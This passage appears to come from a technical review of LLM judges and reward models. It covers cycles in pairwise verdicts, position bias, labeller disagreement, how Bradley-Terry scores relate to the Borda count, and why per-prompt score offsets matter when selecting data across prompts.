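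| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large gap, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Small gap, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Two small gaps | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models it was comparing were similar, which is expected if most cycles come from errors on close comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of strict cycles is more surprising, because its verdicts mostly depended on which response came first. Xu and colleagues averaged over both orders, and they suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, then decided its verdicts. Such a bias produces no cycles, so a low rate doesn't show that a model judges well.

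Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted strict cycles in four models' judgments of news summaries. For each of 30 articles, the models compared eight summaries, which form 56 triples. When they judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one, since a single cycle among 56 triples is a rate of just 1.8%. The highest rate for any article was 30%, from Mistral Small 3.1, slightly more than coin tosses would produce. When the models judged fluency, cycles affected more articles, up to two thirds for one model. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so they differed little in fluency.

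Gupta and Kumar also reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then checked whether the resulting rankings agreed better with human ratings. For coherence, agreement improved for one judge, worsened for another and stayed the same for the other two. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores had already matched the human ranking about as well as the corrected verdicts did.

Some studies report much higher rates, but they count only triples in which the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A judge that tossed a coin would violate transitivity in half of these triples, compared with a quarter of all triples. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small model, Llama 3 8B.

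In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that, for the model Qwen2.5-Max, 68% of responses belong to a group in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other. Groups in which all the responses tie are excluded. A comparison counts as a tie if the judge changes its verdict when the two responses are shown in the opposite order, so a few close comparisons can link many responses into one group. The 68% is therefore not comparable with the share of triples that form cycles.

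Yu and colleagues used their method to clean training data for a smaller judge, discarding about a fifth of the comparisons. The proportion of responses in such groups fell from 64% to 51%, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved choosing responses, ranking models and training, and infers that most cycles are noise. This inference is plausible but not secure, because a method that needs a ranking may work better on data without cycles even if some cycles reflect real preferences.

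### Position bias and the choice of baseline

Position bias can create cycles by itself. Suppose a judge always picks the first response it reads. If it reads A before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If it reads A before C instead, they form a consistent ranking, even though the verdicts depend only on reading order in both cases.

On more than 96% of prompts, changing the order of the responses changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent. When it compared three similar models, changing the order changed none of its verdicts on 217 of the 805 prompts, and only one of its 68 violations occurred on those prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, and suggest that the judge's criteria may be circular when responses are close. One case is weak evidence for this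 second cause, although more such cases appeared under some other instructions. For example, when the judge reasoned step by step with a checklist, five of its violations were on prompts where the order made no difference.

Reasoning step by step without a checklist raised the number of prompts with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised violations from 68 to 153 and strict cycles from 23 to 47. Less position bias therefore doesn't guarantee fewer cycles.

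Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random. It slightly increased violations for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences often averaged out to a near-tie.

These inconsistencies mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared whole models. They ran every pairing of 20 language models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and no strict cycle remained after they averaged the results over all prompts. When they used one random order and a single verdict for each comparison, at least one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

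Even without cycles, the ranking depended on which model was the baseline. AlpacaEval saves money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent and ranking the models by their win rates. Any opponent would give the same order if each model had a single score that determined all its win rates. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which suggests that the two are equal. But GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it only 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

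Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, and on average 61% kept their rank from one baseline to another. Some changes may reflect tiny differences between closely matched models. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the pairings made the ranking independent of any one baseline and brought it closer to the human votes on Arena. With a correction for response length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single scale can thus summarize many comparisons well even when it doesn't fit all of them.

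### Several orderings in one model

Averaging treats inconsistent verdicts as noise around one order. Chawla and colleagues argue that a model may instead switch between several orders, like the three labellers in the table. Their test ruled out a single order with equal, independent noise for nearly all the models and tasks they studied. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B had to say whom a runaway car should hit. It usually chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

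They describe such choices with a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the model draws one ordering at random, with some orderings more likely than others. It then either chooses according to that ordering's Bradley-Terry scores or picks one of the two outputs with equal probability. If different orderings dominate on different pairs, the overall choices can form a cycle even though each ordering is consistent.

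A mixture of orderings will always fit past choices at least as well as a single ordering, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. It matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and for comparing the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

For the moral dilemmas, the researchers also fitted the mixture to votes from many people. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women. A second, with a weight of 26%, favored law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. This is some evidence that people divide into groups with opposed orderings, which could produce lasting majority cycles, but it doesn't show that the majorities in these votes form a cycle.

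The orderings inside language models are more speculative. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could produce the same pattern, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings, such as evidence from the models' written reasoning. Several of the fits were also unreliable. The mixture may therefore usefully describe a model's choices without describing how the model makes them.

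#### What city populations show about cycles

The right order of cities by population is known, so the violations on that task come from the models' errors. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, made inconsistent choices about Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States. In two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, Denver came third out of 50 cities, nearly level with New York. In its most common ordering, Denver came 41st. Triples that included Denver violated the test's condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples.

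Models that knew the facts better were more consistent. Qwen 3.6 35B's violation rate was on average 0.02 percentage points above chance, compared with 6.3 points for the smaller OLMo 3 7B.

Errors can produce strict cycles too, so a cycle in judgments of poems doesn't show that the poems have no order of quality.

Whether a majority cycle rules out a single scale, however, depends on what "better" means. If the better response is the one most users prefer, a cycle among all users does rule out a single scale, because the scale is supposed to represent those majority preferences. If the better response is the one more helpful to the person who asked, majority preferences are only evidence about helpfulness, and that evidence may be wrong.

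### Cycles in one person's judgments

Majority cycles can arise from disagreement between people, even if each person's judgments are consistent. A cycle in one careful person's judgments would be more direct evidence against a single scale, but none of the studies above measures how often individuals produce such cycles when comparing responses. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but report cycle rates only for model judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive and uses the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation, which leaves open how much of the intransitivity comes from disagreement between people.

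The missing figure also matters for judging models. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which tested language models on choices between priced items, points out that people are inconsistent too. The useful comparison is between a model's consistency and that of the people whose judgments it replaces.

Amidei proposed using transitivity to check individual labellers, but did not collect data. The test is easy to pass. When a labeller compares three outputs in pairs, six of the eight possible sets of verdicts are transitive, so someone who clicks at random passes 75% of the time. If ties are allowed, this falls to 48%, because only 13 of the 27 possible sets are transitive.

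Ordinary slips also complicate the test, but asking each question twice shows how many cycles they could cause. If a labeller makes an error with probability e, two independent answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the probability that slips alone make a triple form a cycle. So if a labeller reverses 10% of their verdicts when they see the same pairs some weeks later, slips should produce cycles in about 5% of triples. That share should be lower if slips are concentrated on close pairs.

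If a labeller instead produces cycles in 15% of triples, they may be counting attributes or changing their standard from pair to pair. Amidei warns that a changing standard is likely when the question is as broad as overall quality. Researchers could check by asking the same labeller to compare the same poems first for overall quality and then only for how funny they are. If the cycles disappear in the second round, the broad question probably caused them.

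## Open-ended requests on which readers disagree

A single score can misrepresent a group of readers even if each reader has a consistent ranking and majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 100 readers rank three retirement poems as follows:

| Number of readers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 55 votes to 45, so a majority prefers A to each of the others. But B beats C by 100 votes to none, which gives B the highest average win rate, at 72.5%, compared with 55% for A and 22.5% for C. If readers compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts B 0.53 above A, and A 0.99 above C. These scores predict that 63% of readers prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

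### How a reward model counts votes

B comes first because the fit matches each response's total wins, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens whenever the data contain hidden context, their term for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. The fitted scores then put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the example, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. The proof covers an ideal case with unlimited votes, where every pair is equally likely to be compared and the model can give any response any score.

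B may be the right poem to pick, since nobody ranks it last and 45 readers like A least. But a developer who fits Bradley-Terry scores has chosen the Borda count over other voting rules, perhaps without realising it. One awkward property of the Borda count is that adding a poem can change which of the others scores higher. Without C, A would have scored above B, even though every reader considers C worse than B.

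Labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 55 readers who like A best falsely rank C above B, the totals become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much each reader cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the poorer ones a great deal.

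Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and annoys the other 80%, who each lose one point. Including it gains students 1.2 points on average, but they vote 80 to 20 against it. If the information were worth only 1 point to the students who need it, including it would lose students 0.6 points on average, and the vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average value, however many votes it has. They also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

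Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by average value if readers' deviations from that average are independent and have the same spread for every response. These conditions could hold if tastes vary haphazardly from poem to poem. The deviations are not independent if some readers love all comic verse and others hate it, because a reader who values one comic poem more than the average reader does will then tend to do the same for other comic poems.

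The same problem can arise for a reward model when labellers answer different questions. In a data set from Anthropic, half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. The combined model could not distinguish labellers who answered different questions from labellers who disagreed. They tested all three models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

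### Twenty-five readers for each response

Most data sets have too few votes per pair to show how readers are split. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more votes per pair for *Artificial Hivemind*. They started with 37,426 requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used another model to pick out 26,070 open-ended ones, which they called Infinity-Chat.

Its 31,250 human judgments cover only 50 of those prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs. The researchers grouped similar responses and took one from each group, because language models often repeat one another. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, for example, most of the metaphors compared it to a river. The ratings therefore cover a more varied set of responses than a user would normally see.

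Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all 25 people choose the same option and highest, at 2.32 bits, if five people choose each of the five options. Most pairs had high entropy. But entropy also counts differences in strength of preference. If 13 people say that a response is slightly better and 12 say that it is much better, the entropy is about 1 bit, although all 25 prefer the same response.

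For comparisons, the researchers therefore also used a simpler measure. They gave each response its votes plus half the votes for the middle option, then counted the smaller share as disagreement. If 15 people prefer one response, 6 prefer the other and 4 choose the middle option, disagreement is 8 out of 25, or 32%. This measure is also flawed, because it reaches its maximum of 50% both when readers split evenly and when all 25 agree that the responses are similar. The middle option covered both "similar" and "hard to tell", so the data don't show whether readers who chose it thought the responses were similar or couldn't decide.

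Jiang and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between models' scores and the average human judgment. These are the results on pairs for the best of six reward models and the best model judge:

| Pairs tested | Tulu 3 reward model | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 pairs | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| The 65% that readers found most similar | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| The 65% with most disagreement | 0.17 | 0.03 |

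The results for ratings of single responses are less clear. The reward models had an average correlation of 0.33 with human ratings over all 750 responses and −0.07 on the 30 with the highest entropy. For model judges, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.07. But 30 responses is a small sample, and the result depends on how disagreement is measured. When the researchers instead picked the 30 responses with the smallest majorities, the reward models' correlation was 0.38, slightly higher than for the full set.

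Selecting responses of similar quality also made less difference than the main result suggests. When the researchers kept the 40% of responses to each prompt with the closest ratings, the reward models' correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33, depending on the selection method. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.16 only when they selected from all prompts together. Model judges did somewhat worse in both cases.

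Some of these falls in correlation would occur even with a perfect scorer. If a population splits evenly on two poems, the average of 25 votes leans one way or the other by chance, and no model could predict which way. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall, than among people in general. A low correlation on contested pairs therefore shows that readers have little consensus for the models to match, but it does not show that the models judge those pairs badly.

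Jiang and colleagues also complain that reward models give very different scores to responses that people like equally. Testing this requires measuring the gaps between the scores directly, because rank correlations depend only on order.

### Why labellers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why labellers disagree, then measured how often they do in two existing data sets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four labellers, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. Labellers preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. The original public version of HelpSteer2 had excluded the pairs with high disagreement.

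The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and identified ten causes. A pair can have more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
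| Refusals over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated a server's command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Another prompt asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and the labellers' choices for that prompt seem to have depended on taste.

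Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than labelling mistakes. The table gives only limited support for this, because it has no row for labellers who misread a response or clicked carelessly. The last row covers errors in the responses, which some labellers may have missed or minded less than others. Nearly any two responses also differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a difference to explain a disagreement. It would help to know how often responses also differ in these ways when labellers agree.

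In the second half of the study, Zhang and colleagues examined how reward models score contested pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicted a rating for each response on the five-point scale. The two predicted ratings in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie and 1.22 when they disagreed. The researchers describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs, and report the same pattern for other reward models. For this model, though, the average gap on contested pairs is about halfway between the averages for clear wins and ties.

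The model did no better at recognising the sharpest disagreements. Its average gap rose to 1.34 when some labellers strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, also favoured one response on pairs that most labellers had called a tie, giving it an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs with an agreed winner.

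One reason for the overconfidence is that developers often reduce the votes to a single majority label. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on every MultiPref vote instead, its average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains on the split of votes. This gives the reward model more information, but distinguishing groups with opposed preferences from readers who share a weak preference requires models that represent several groups of readers.

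### Slips, absent preferences and different readings

Later researchers have interpreted disagreement very differently. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats much of it as error and estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference data ranges from very low to nearly 50%, where 50% is the error rate of random guessing. Such estimates are hard to interpret when there is no agreed right answer, because a sincere minority vote can look just like a mistake.

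*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that attributes disagreement to ambiguous language, personal interpretation and differing values. It also cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups. If a group with distinctive preferences is always outvoted, discarding minority labels as noise removes that group's preferences from the training data.

Some developers try to separate labelling errors from disagreements. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* discards logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps certain disagreements. For example, one labeller might rate the first response good and the second normal, while another rates the first good and the second bad. But these labellers agree on which response is better, so the example doesn't show how to handle readers who rank the responses in opposite orders.

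A labeller may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine votes. It cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion about. Other people form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out, and might form a different one next week.

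Other labellers have stable preferences but judge by different standards, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Asking each labeller again won't reveal this difference, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.

Careless or unstable answers need not cancel out across labellers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removed labellers may also have held different views from the rest, so inconsistency may not explain the whole change. Judging harm also differs from choosing between two poems, where labellers may form a preference more easily by reading both.

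*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment on how stable people's comparisons of responses are. Ten people compared the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first marked it "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had marked it "slightly better". In the rest, they switched or called the two about the same.

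Asking the same person twice gives a baseline for disagreement between people. If slips are independent, two people with identical tastes will disagree about as often as one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. So if a quarter of strong preferences don't last three days, a similar rate of disagreement between labellers isn't evidence that their tastes differ. Only disagreement above that rate needs another explanation. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated judgments for the pairs they classified, so their baseline is unknown.

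### Predicting which stories readers like

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) show in *LitBench* that a reward model can learn a good deal from one set of readers that helps it predict the choices of another, so taste in fiction is not purely personal. They collected stories from a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a writing prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories and tested them on 2,480 pairs from later years.

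The best Bradley-Terry model picked the more popular story in 78% of test pairs, although it gave each story only one number. Among models without this training, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time, and small models were right about 56% to 60% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges might do better. Training a model to explain its reasoning before choosing reduced accuracy to 72%.

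The researchers tried to rule out simple explanations for why one story beat the other. Both stories in a pair had to have at least 10 votes. The winner had to be clearly ahead, and it had to be the later of the two so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. Longer stories had won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner. A model trained without this last step reached only 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

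Fein and colleagues also looked for features that predict success. A simple model using 32 features of the text got 61% of pairs right. Readers tended to favour characters' inner thoughts and witty dialogue, and to dislike long explanations of an invented world. These are recognisable literary qualities, which suggests that the votes reflect more than timing or luck. The paper also cites a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which expert readers largely agreed when they ranked creative prose and poetry.

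This is good evidence that a single score can capture much of what a crowd prefers. It is weaker evidence about how far individual readers agree. Suppose 60% of readers always prefer a funny story and 40% always prefer a sad one. The funny story gets more votes every time, so a model that scores funny stories higher predicts every winner, even though 40% of readers disagree with every result. Requiring a clear winner also removed many of the pairs on which the crowd was most evenly divided.

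The score predicted other readers' choices less well. The researchers had two GPT models write new stories for 40 of the prompts and used their reward model to choose the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story chosen as best only 56.4% of the time. The reward model scored 67% on one of five other writing tests and between 47% and 54% on the rest. Some of these tests compared edited drafts.

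The weak transfer may mean that the model learned the preferences of one forum. But stories by the same language model may also differ less in quality than stories by many human writers, and judging edits is a different task. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on humour, social dynamics and an author's reputation, and that their benchmark reduces creative quality to "a single axis of comparison".

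Even if a reward model trained on the forum's votes predicted popularity perfectly, that wouldn't show that the more popular stories are better written, just as sales figures don't show which novels are better written. The model would be just as accurate if the forum's readers had poor taste.

### Which disagreements count against a single scale

Readers can agree far more when they share a narrow standard. For *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), pairs of labellers judged long answers to exam and forum questions against a reference answer, mainly for accuracy and completeness. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the *LFQA-E* labellers had to pass a consistency test first.

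The same study shows how to distinguish a model's weakness from a lack of consensus among readers. Three new readers with doctorates matched 83% of the English labels, while the best automatic method matched 67%, so there is clearly a standard that people can apply better than models do. On Infinity-Chat's most contested pairs, readers may have no consensus for a better model to match.

For the retirement poems, one can separate the sources of disagreement by changing one thing at a time:

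| Source of disagreement | What should reduce it | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling errors | More careful or repeated judgments | The labels, not the scale |
| A vague prompt | More detail about the retiree and the party | One score for the prompt as written |
| Different readings of "better" | A stated standard, such as how funny the poem is | One score that covers every standard |
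| Different tastes | None of these | One scale for all readers |

A person who requests a poem for a retirement party may not mention that the retiree hates golf. This is a problem for a reward model, which has to score the poems without that information. The poems may still have an order for this party, because the person who made the request may know exactly which one suits the guests, even if labellers have to guess.

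Differences in taste are harder to remove. Suppose all the readers know about the retiree, agree that the question is which poem is funnier, and give the same answers a month later. If some still laugh at the puns and others don't, no single ranking of how funny the poems are can be right for all of them. Each reader may still have a complete ranking, so their disagreement is evidence that there are many scales rather than none. A developer can combine these rankings into one but has to choose a rule, and the 55 readers who prefer A may reasonably object to the Borda count.

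Length is the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' table. Disagreements about it can belong in either of the last two groups, or they can arise because the prompt leaves out what the person wants. Someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift may want a quick answer in a shop or a full discussion at home. If labellers know which and still disagree about length, they probably differ in taste.

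## Comparing responses to different prompts

The comparisons so far have been between responses to the same prompt. Developers also compare across prompts, for example when they keep the highest-scoring 30% of a training set that mixes poems, recipes and computer code. To do that, they need a scale on which a good sonnet can rank above or below a good bug fix.

### In what respect a sonnet can beat a bug fix

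Suppose one user asks for a sonnet about the sea, and another asks for a fix to a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The sonnet delights its reader but has 13 lines instead of 14. The fix works, and the programmer thinks no more about it.

Which response is better depends on the covering consideration. The sonnet is better on user satisfaction, but the bug fix is better on the share of requirements met, because the sonnet misses one. Their relative value as training data depends on the model being trained. A model that already repairs such crashes reliably would gain little from another example, while a weaker one might gain more from the fix than from the sonnet.

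None of these is easy to measure. Two users who both report a satisfaction of 4 out of 5 may not be equally pleased. The sonnet meets four of five requirements (80%) if we count the topic, the banned word, the rhyme, the metre and the number of lines separately, but only two of three (67%) if we count the last three together as "is a proper sonnet".

Comparing responses to different prompts also differs from ranking the prompts themselves. A request to check a medicine's dose matters more than a request for a limerick, but a superb limerick can answer its prompt better than a careless dose check answers its own. One could also rank prompts by difficulty, by how well models usually respond to them, or by how much a model learns from training on them. A mediocre proof may be the best response any model has given to a very hard problem. Someone comparing models' abilities might give credit for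 that, but it doesn't make the proof any better for the user.

People can make some comparisons across prompts fairly consistently. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked labellers which of two responses better answered its own prompt, with "equal" as a third option. In one example, a labeller preferred a list of fruits to a response that ignored its prompt and gave advice about sunscreen and litter. Labellers agreed on 62% of these comparisons for summaries and 69% for conversational responses, compared with 69% and 70% when both responses had the same prompt. These results concern only one standard, how well a response answers its prompt, and labellers might agree much less about which response is more valuable.

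The training method in the same study mixes the two kinds of ranking. It raises the probability of the winning prompt-response pair relative to the losing pair. A pair's probability is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the response given that prompt, so training can partly meet this goal by raising the probability of the winning prompt, without improving the model's response. Even so, the trained model's win rate exceeded that of a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 points on conversations.

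### The prompt offset

Bradley-Terry training on same-prompt pairs can't settle how a sonnet's score should relate to a bug fix's. Let r(x, A) be the score of response A to prompt x, and let c(x) be any amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding c(x) to the scores of both responses leaves their difference unchanged:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding an offset c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes no prediction or training penalty. The offset can be different for every prompt. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help determine it, because it cancels in each one. Ratings of individual responses do constrain it, since a model trained to predict a rating of 3 incurs a large penalty if it predicts 103.

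Suppose a developer has two sonnets and two bug fixes and wants to keep two of the four responses. Users have rated each response from 0 to 4, but the developer sees only the reward model's scores. The table shows three sets of scores that differ only in the offset for the bug-fix prompt:

| Response | User's rating | Original scores | Fixes raised by 2 | Fixes lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
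| Sonnet A | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet B | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fix A | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Fix B | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Two responses kept | | Sonnet A, Fix A | Fix A, Fix B | Sonnet A, Sonnet B |
| Average rating of those kept | | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

All three sets predict that labellers will prefer Sonnet A to Sonnet B, and Fix A to Fix B, 73% of the time. No test that only compares responses to the same prompt could distinguish the sets, even though one keeps the two best responses and another keeps the two worst.

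### Uses in which the offset cancels

The offset makes no difference for many purposes. A developer who shows each user the best of several responses compares only responses to that user's prompt. Comparing two language models by their average scores is also safe if both answer the same prompts, because each offset shifts both averages equally. But if one model answers mostly sonnet requests and the other mostly bug reports, the offsets can determine which model appears better.

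The offset also cancels in the ideal result of penalised reinforcement learning, where a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). Adding an offset c(x) to the score multiplies that product by exp(c(x)/β) for every response to the prompt, and this shared factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

The training program approaches this ideal in small steps, using what is called a policy gradient. In the simplest version, it samples a response and adjusts the model to make that response more likely, in proportion to its score. Write π(y) for the probability of response y, and ∇ for the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The offset then contributes the following to the average step:

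c(x) × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = c(x) × ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities always total 1, so no adjustment can raise them all.

But the offset cancels only on average. Suppose the comic and quiet retirement poems are equally likely and score 1.3 and 0.4. Sampling the comic poem pushes the model towards it by 0.65, and sampling the quiet poem pushes the model towards that one by 0.2, so the average push is 0.225 towards the comic poem. With 100 added to both scores, the pushes are 50.65 and 50.2. The average is still 0.225, but detecting it would take a very large number of samples. Developers usually avoid this problem by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt, which removes the offset exactly.

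Direct Preference Optimization scores a response as β × log(new probability / old probability), where the old and new probabilities are those the model gives the response before and after training. Rearranging the formula for the ideal probabilities shows that this implied score equals the original score minus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, but the implied scores are no more comparable across prompts than a reward model's. Because the new probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1, a prompt with uniformly excellent responses can't have higher implied scores throughout than a prompt with uniformly poor ones.

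### Selecting from a pool of prompts

The offset doesn't cancel when a developer filters a data set that covers many prompts or accepts every response above a fixed score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes a test for this kind of selection. The tester pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and measures their average quality using separate labels, such as human ratings. The tester also reports separately how well the scores rank responses to the same prompt.

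The researchers took their main pool from HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, and they kept the top 30%, or 454 responses. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and choosing the highest-rated responses would give 3.73. Selections by six reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

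If the offsets were meaningless, removing them should not make the selection worse. To test this, the researchers generated twelve other responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the score of each response in the pool. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The rating fell whether the researchers kept 10% of the pool or 70%.

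Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B lost the most from subtracting the averages, which replaced half of the responses it had selected. The dropped responses had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65, which is worse than a random selection. The same thing happens in the four-response example if we start with the scores that keep both fixes. Subtracting each prompt's average gives both A responses a score of 0.5 and both B responses a score of −0.5, so Sonnet A, which its user rated 2, replaces Fix B, rated 3.

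The result also appeared outside HelpSteer and when Claude models acted as judges. In a pool of news summaries, the selected summaries covered less of the important content after the averages were subtracted for five of the six models, though the drop was clear for only four. In a pool of responses to prompts with checkable instructions, the share of selected responses that followed every instruction fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. When two Claude models judged HelpSteer responses, subtracting the averages lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

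#### Why the offsets were informative

Bradley-Terry training allows any offset for each prompt, but a reward model ends up with particular offsets because it applies one learned scoring rule to every prompt. If the rule lowers a response's score for factual errors or ignored instructions, and all four responses to a difficult prompt have such faults, all four will tend to score low. Training does not push the model to add an offset that would hide this. Scores for different prompts may therefore be roughly comparable, even though training never compares them directly.

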